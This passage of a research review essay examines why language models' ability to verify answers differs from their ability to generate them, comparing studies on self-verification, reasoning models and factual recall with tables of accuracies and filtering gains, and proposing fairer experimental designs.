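The medical-image study by Jin and colleagues, which found that verifiers favour their own mistakes even after adjusting for such differences, also suggests why. The researchers hid a wrong answer and asked the model to solve the problem again. In 79% of cases, it repeated the mistake or gave an answer compatible with it. A model that makes the same mistake twice will accept its own wrong answer even if it has no preference for its own style. The study used fairly small open models, and the rate may be lower for problems that a model can check by a different method than it used to solve them.

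Family names are also an imperfect guide to how different two models are. The DeepSeek models in the study by Lu and colleagues are versions of Qwen fine-tuned on text generated by DeepSeek-R1, so some pairs counted as cross-family are actually related. This probably makes the benefit of an unrelated verifier look smaller than it is.

Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after post-training. Average solving accuracy improved by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. On their own answers, the post-trained models had a higher F and a smaller gain. On answers from other families, their gains increased, especially for Qwen3. The generators from other families were nearly the same before and after, so this increase is good evidence that post-training made the models better verifiers. The smaller gain on their own answers doesn't contradict this, because post-training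 had changed those answers too.

Other kinds of training can improve one role without the other. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) tested how well models could check a fixed set of solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Models trained only to generate answers improved little as verifiers, and some got noticeably worse. Models trained to check their own solutions also became better at checking the DeepSeek model's. Two models of the same size and solving ability could therefore differ considerably as verifiers.

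### Why reasoning models gain little from self-verification

Self-verification gained almost nothing for the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which work through problems at length before answering. The older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families gained more. Lu and colleagues note that this seems to contradict the finding that the gap grows with training compute. Much of the conflict comes from the choice of metric. Lu and colleagues measured absolute gains, and Song and colleagues found no upward trend in those either. The studies also used different models, and the compute trend was unreliable outside base models. The difference between the older and newer families still needs an explanation.

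Lu and colleagues propose that the newer models already check their work while solving a problem, so a separate check adds little. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "mistake", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older families. However, this comparison covers only four families, which differ in many other ways, and a model can write "wait" without finding a mistake.

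In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often such checking corrects an answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and used a language model to mark every point where a solution reached a possible final answer. More than 90% of the later reasoning left the answer unchanged or restated a correct answer in another form, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong answer.

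Two of the eight models were also in the study by Lu and colleagues. The table compares the accuracy of their first answer with that of their final answer, and gives the net share of errors removed in between:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, first → final | Errors removed | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, first → final | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.2% → 97.4% | 67% | 85.2% → 90.8% | 38% |
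| OlympiadBench | 72.7% → 80.3% | 28% | 59.0% → 64.3% | 13% |
| AMC | 91.6% → 92.8% | 14% | 76.4% → 79.2% | 12% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% → 70.8% | 9% | 33.8% → 35.4% | 2% |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% → 82.1% | 2% | 53.3% → 52.1% | −3% |
| Average accuracy | 81.2% → 84.7% | 19% | 61.5% → 64.4% | 8% |

The average improvements of about 3 points are similar to what many of the base models gained on GSM8K from separate yes-or-no verdicts. Checking during the solution could therefore have already produced a gain of that size, leaving less for separate verdicts to add, especially on problems like those in MATH-500. It poorly explains small gains on AIME problems, where the checking removed hardly any errors. These figures leave out any checking before a model's first answer, so they may understate the total effect.

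Higher base accuracy is probably a larger part of the explanation. If L is 3, raising base accuracy from 0.50 to 0.85 reduces the filtering gain from 25 points to 9. The improvement between Qwen3-8B's first and final answers would reduce the gain only from 11.6 to 9.6. Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning and found that first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of later checking grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. In those models at least, the training reduced headroom almost entirely by improving first answers.

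The experimental set-up may have reduced the headroom further. Lu and colleagues limited outputs to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) and discarded any that did not reach a final answer. Kang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B needed more than 10,000 tokens on average to reach even its first answer on AIME 2024, so the limit would remove many attempts at hard problems. The remaining answers probably come from easier problems and include fewer mistakes.

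Less headroom alone can't reduce the gain to almost nothing if L stays at 3 and at least a tenth of the answers are wrong. L must also be low for these models' own answers, which fits the finding that F rises with model strength in self-verification. Earlier checking could cause this, because it would leave behind the mistakes that the model can't detect. A tendency to repeat the same mistakes could also cause it, even if the model had never checked its work.

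An experiment could separate these two causes by stopping each solution at its first answer, then having the model judge both that answer and the final one. If earlier checking leaves fewer errors to catch, self-verification should improve the first answers more than the final ones. If the model instead repeats its mistakes when judging, self-verification should improve both only slightly.

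## Comparing tasks: why factual recall shows a gap on one metric and none on another

Comparing one model's results on two tasks raises similar problems to comparing two models on one task. Factual recall is the best-documented case. Song and colleagues found that filtering gains almost nothing on trivia questions, and called such tasks "unimprovable". Davidson and colleagues found that models can verify a fact before they can produce it. These findings can both be true because the two groups measured different things.

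### Filtering answers to trivia questions

Song and colleagues tested models on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. An answer counted as correct if it was one of the reference answers to the question. Each model scored its own answers by the probability it gave to the word "Correct". These are the gains for Qwen-2 models in percentage points, with the gains from the same method on school mathematics for comparison:

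| Model size | Base accuracy, trivia | Gain, top 20% kept | Gain, score of 0.8 or more | GSM8K gain, top 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 6.51% | −0.06 | −0.05 | 3.39 |
| 1.5B | 13.87% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 5.27 |
| 7B | 29.09% | 0.79 | −0.05 | 4.66 |
| 72B | 41.45% | 0.28 | −0.05 | 2.38 |

The 0.79-point gain in the third row is the largest among the 21 models tested. A shortage of errors to remove can't explain why the gains are so small, since even the 72B model gets most of the questions wrong. The 72B model's gain on GSM8K implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.18. With the same ratio and a base accuracy of 41%, filtering would raise accuracy by about 4 points if all the questions were equally hard.

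Song and colleagues suggest that a model that hasn't learned a fact can neither answer a trivia question about it nor check the answer. Another possible explanation is that the model gives much the same answer every time. If the 72B model always answered the same 41% of questions correctly and always failed on the rest, even a perfect verifier would not improve its accuracy. Average accuracy doesn't show how many questions had a mixture of right and wrong answers, so the result could reflect poor verification, a lack of variety or both. The trivia results also cover only one-word verdicts, so they don't show whether written reasoning would have helped.

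### Verification before generation

Davidson and colleagues wanted to control how often a model had seen each fact, which is nearly impossible with real facts, so they invented 150. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten paraphrases of each fact and fine-tuned models on them, using two sizes from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), with between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

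After each pass through the training data, the researchers asked the models to produce the facts and to judge whether statements about them were true or false. The training data contained no questions of either kind. For verification, they reported balanced accuracy and asked about each statement twice, once whether it was correct and once whether it was incorrect, so that a model couldn't do well by always agreeing.

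In all eight models, verification improved before generation. At some points verification was well above chance while generation was still near zero, which guessing can't explain. The gap usually closed with more training, though the smaller Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The training loss fell steadily, so it didn't show when the gap opened or closed. After further training on unrelated facts, generation collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy.

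They then looked for the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models, using facts from 2002 to 2024 that differ in how much people write about them. They describe three regimes:

- With too little exposure, a model can neither produce nor verify a fact. Lottery draws from the early years are closest to this, and the Gemini models could produce almost none of the winning numbers from before 2010.
- With more exposure, a gap opens. On basketball scores from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 84%.
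- With enough exposure, a model can do both. On closing values of the S&P 500 share index, both model families were more than 90% accurate.

The table averages the results over the three kinds of fact and adds Youden's J, which allows for guessing:

| Model | Generation accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Difference | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
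| GPT 5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

GPT 5.4 nano has the largest difference and is the worst verifier. It accepts 71% of false statements and only 49% of true ones, and its generation accuracy is zero partly because it refuses to answer many questions. For the other five models, J is within five points of generation accuracy. A model that knows some facts and guesses about the rest should produce the same result, so the averages are weak evidence that these models recognise facts they can't produce. The basketball scores from around 2013 are stronger evidence, because J is 0.68 for those questions and generation accuracy is 0.50.

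### Whose answers the model judges

Davidson and colleagues distinguish two ways of looking at the gap. Under the *search-engine lens*, which their experiments use, a user proposes an answer and asks the model whether it is right. Under the *self-improvement lens*, which Song and colleagues' trivia test uses, the model judges its own answer.

To illustrate the first, Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about the score of a basketball game from 2013, and that Alice is right. If they ask GPT 5.4 for the score, it is as likely to be wrong as right. If they ask it to judge each of their scores, it accepts only Alice's 70% of the time, only Bob's 2.4% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time. Verification is clearly useful here, but Alice had to supply the right answer.

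A simplified version of the lottery test shows how a model can do well on one metric and gain nothing on the other. Suppose a model remembers two of the five winning numbers in a draw and accepts any proposal that contains both. It will almost never produce the full draw, but it will always accept the true numbers. Davidson and colleagues make their false draws by changing two of the five numbers. In 70% of cases, this removes at least one number the model remembers, so it rejects 70% of the false draws. Its balanced accuracy is 85%.

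If the model judges its own answers, they all pass, because each one contains the two numbers it remembers and three guesses. The false positive rate is 100%, and filtering gains nothing. Remembering two numbers lets the model catch mistakes in answers it didn't write, but doesn't help with its own because it already used those numbers to produce them.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. The model gave "Volvo", which counts as correct, a probability of 0.01, and "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58, 0.76. When asked whether particular answers were true, it gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.98 and "Stellantis", another vehicle manufacturer, almost zero. A test with only those two candidates would make it look like a nearly perfect verifier. But it also gave "BMW", the wrong answer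 it was most likely to generate, a probability of 0.94, slightly more than the 0.93 it gave "Volvo". Filtering its samples with these scores would leave it wrong about 98% of the time, as before.

### Separating the metric from the model

The two groups also used different models and facts, so the metric might not be the only reason their results differ. Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because the models had seen the facts in Natural Questions often enough for generation and verification to converge. This is hard to reconcile with the 21 models' accuracies, which range from 6% to 46%. It is more plausible that a model knows some facts thoroughly and others not at all. But filtering would also gain nothing on facts in the middle regime if the model never produced the right answer, so we can't tell from a filtering gain near zero which regime a fact is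 in.

A better test keeps the model and the questions the same and changes only the candidates. Gekhman and colleagues did this with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and scored them with a probe of the model's internal activations. These are the average accuracies:

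| Answer submitted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One sample at random | 13.3% |
| The answer from always choosing the most likely next word | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 22.0% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the correct answer added if the model never sampled it | 32.0% |
| A correct answer whenever the model sampled one | 44.3% |

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Adding the missing correct answers raised accuracy by 8.3 points, because the probe often ranked them above every wrong answer. The models therefore held information about answers they almost never produced, which fits the findings of Davidson and colleagues. Filtering can't use that information, which fits the findings of Song and colleagues. However, the researchers trained the probe on labelled answers, so its scores may reveal more than the model could express in a verdict.

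Missing answers are only part of the problem. The model sampled a correct answer on 44.3% of the questions, but on about a fifth of all questions, the probe ranked a wrong answer above a correct one. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of these correct samples were guesses, which a model would have no basis for ranking above its other guesses.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. The probe gains 10.4 points over a random sample but only 2.5 over always choosing the most likely next word. Majority voting achieves most of the larger gain without any verifier. On factual questions, random sampling often replaces a model's best answer with a worse one, and much of the gain from selection comes from recovering the better answer. Song and colleagues sampled at a lower temperature (0.7 instead of 1) and excluded the least likely words, which would have reduced this part of the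 gain.

### How wrong candidates set the difficulty

Under the search-engine lens, the researcher has to choose which wrong answers to use, and absurd ones like "Banana" for the capital of France are too easy to reject. For this reason, Gekhman and colleagues took wrong answers from the model's own samples rather than drawing them at random.

Some of the false statements about invented facts were easy to reject. The appendix to Davidson and colleagues' paper describes pairing an invented answer with a real question, for example by asking whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. A model that knows how doctors treat malaria can reject this without having learned anything about Hoibalbali. Davidson and colleagues avoided pairing two invented names because they thought such statements would have no clear truth value. This is reasonable, but it means that verification may have come before generation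 partly because it was an easier test.

Another experiment used a wrong answer that was much harder to reject. A model first learned an invented fact, then was trained on paraphrases that replaced the old answer with a new one. It then produced the new answer and stopped producing the old one, but it accepted both as correct. If the old answer is the wrong candidate, balanced accuracy is close to 50% even though generation is nearly perfect. Verification had appeared better than generation, but on this test it is worse, with the same model and the same fact. The test is unusually demanding because nothing in the training data indicated that the old answer was no longer true, but facts about the real world often change without anyone correcting the older text.

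GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a weaker version of this effect when tested on the weekly Billboard chart of popular songs. The models had to reject false claims about which song held a given rank in a given week. When the false claim named a song that had held that rank in a nearby week, the odds of rejecting it were about 40% lower than when it named a random song from the top ten.

The other false statements about real events were also close to the truth, but not equally close. The researchers changed share prices by up to 2% and basketball scores by 1 to 10 points. There is no obvious way to tell whether a 2% error in a share price is as hard to spot as a five-point error in a basketball score. Comparisons over time within one kind of fact are therefore safer than comparisons between kinds.

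### Multiple choice and the number of valid answers

A multiple-choice question shows the model the correct answer, so it can measure recognition even if the model would never have produced that answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used this format in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* to study questions that reverse the order in which a text presents a fact. If an article says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, the direct question is "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and the reverse question is "Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

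The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. When the models had to produce the answer, most did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% of facts in the direct form and 74% in the reverse form. When the models chose from four options, reverse questions were no harder for any of them and easier for nine. The wrong options were of the same type as the correct answer and related to the same theme, so the models could not rely on eliminating absurd ones.

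Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the association in both directions but have trouble retrieving it in one. The answer options may also change the task. A model that sees "Oasis" among them can recall where Oasis first played, which turns the reverse question into a direct one. In either case, the model benefits from seeing the correct answer, which it doesn't see when it judges its own wrong answer.

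Multiple choice also raises base accuracy. Suppose a model knows 40% of the facts in a test and guesses on the rest, both when answering and when judging its own answers. It gets 40% of open questions and 55% of four-option questions right. Its verdicts are right 70% of the time in both formats. The ratio of verification accuracy to generation accuracy is therefore 1.75 for open questions and 1.27 for multiple choice, although the model knows the same facts.

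The pooled gain from filtering also differs, at 17 points for the open questions and 13 for multiple choice, even though filtering produces no gain on any single question.

The number of valid answers has a similar effect. Lu and colleagues include 3SAT among their tasks, where a model has to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. The formulas have two to eight variables and two to eight clauses. A random assignment satisfies a typical clause seven times out of eight, so it will satisfy roughly half of these formulas. In their printed example, all six clauses contain the variable *d*, so setting *d* to true solves it. A matrix product has only one correct value, so a model will almost never guess it.

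### Two clusters of tasks

Lu and colleagues found that nine benchmarks form two clusters. AIME and GSM8K (both mathematics), 3SAT and Sudoku have a higher ratio of verifier accuracy to solver accuracy and larger filtering gains than GPQA, two parts of MMLU, CommonsenseQA and matrix multiplication. They explain that Sudoku and 3SAT are much easier to check than to solve, while checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. They regard the result as confirming what Song and colleagues found on trivia and Sudoku.

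The ratio is poor evidence for this because it rises as solver accuracy falls. For the verifier with T = 0.9 and F = 0.3, the ratio is 7.2 when the solver is right 10% of the time and 0.98 when it is right 90% of the time.

Lu and colleagues also plot verifier accuracy against solver accuracy, and the two clusters lie along different lines. This is better evidence because it compares tasks with similar solver accuracy. The filtering gains are better evidence still. They are larger for the first cluster whether models check their own answers, those of related models or those of models from other families. But self-verification gains are small on every task, so most of the difference between the clusters comes from models checking each other's answers.

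Answer format is another possible explanation. All four tasks in the first cluster have open answers, and four of the five in the second are multiple-choice. In the example of the model that knows 40% of the facts, changing the format alone moved both the ratio and the pooled gain in the direction that Lu and colleagues report. The wrong options in multiple-choice questions are also written to be tempting, whereas an arithmetic slip can produce an answer that is obviously too large.

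Matrix multiplication is the exception, since it has open answers but belongs to the second cluster. Format can't explain that, so it supports the view that some tasks are harder to verify. Freivalds' algorithm, published in the 1970s, checks a matrix product by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector and comparing the results, which takes far less work than recomputing a large product. Lu and colleagues are therefore not quite right that there is no shortcut, though the saving is modest for the four-by-four matrices in this test, and a language model may not use it.

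The theoretical difficulty of a task is a poor guide to such small problems. A 3SAT formula with eight variables has only 256 possible assignments. The Sudoku grids have only 12 empty cells out of 81, and a solver can fill many of them by seeing which number is missing from a row. Song and colleagues used even smaller grids, yet most of their models could hardly solve them or gain from checking. The gap depends on how hard each job is for the models, which reflects their training as well as the mathematics.

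### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A researcher comparing trivia with mathematics would use the same generator and verifier models, sampling temperature and form of verdict for both. Both tasks should use either open-ended questions with one correct answer or multiple-choice questions with the same number of options.

Models should also be allowed the same amount of reasoning when generating answers as when verifying them. Calderon and colleagues found that letting models think before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models trained to reason had stored but could not recall directly. Further increases in thinking seem to help less. Davidson and colleagues saw almost no change in generation accuracy when they raised reasoning effort from low to medium, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports no consistent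 improvement from longer reasoning for most models on 1,000 factual questions. A study that allowed reasoning for verdicts but not for answers could therefore create a gap on factual questions that has little to do with verification.

The researcher would then sample perhaps 64 answers per question and match questions across the two tasks by the generator's success rate on each. On the matched questions, the likelihood ratio or the within-question AUC would show whether one task's errors are harder for the verifier to detect.

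Matching discards every question that the generator always gets right or always gets wrong, which may be most of the trivia questions. The share discarded differs between the tasks and limits how much filtering can achieve, so the researcher should report it alongside the matched results. If the generator never answers a question correctly, the researcher can add the correct answer to the samples, as Gekhman and colleagues did, to test whether the model can recognise it.
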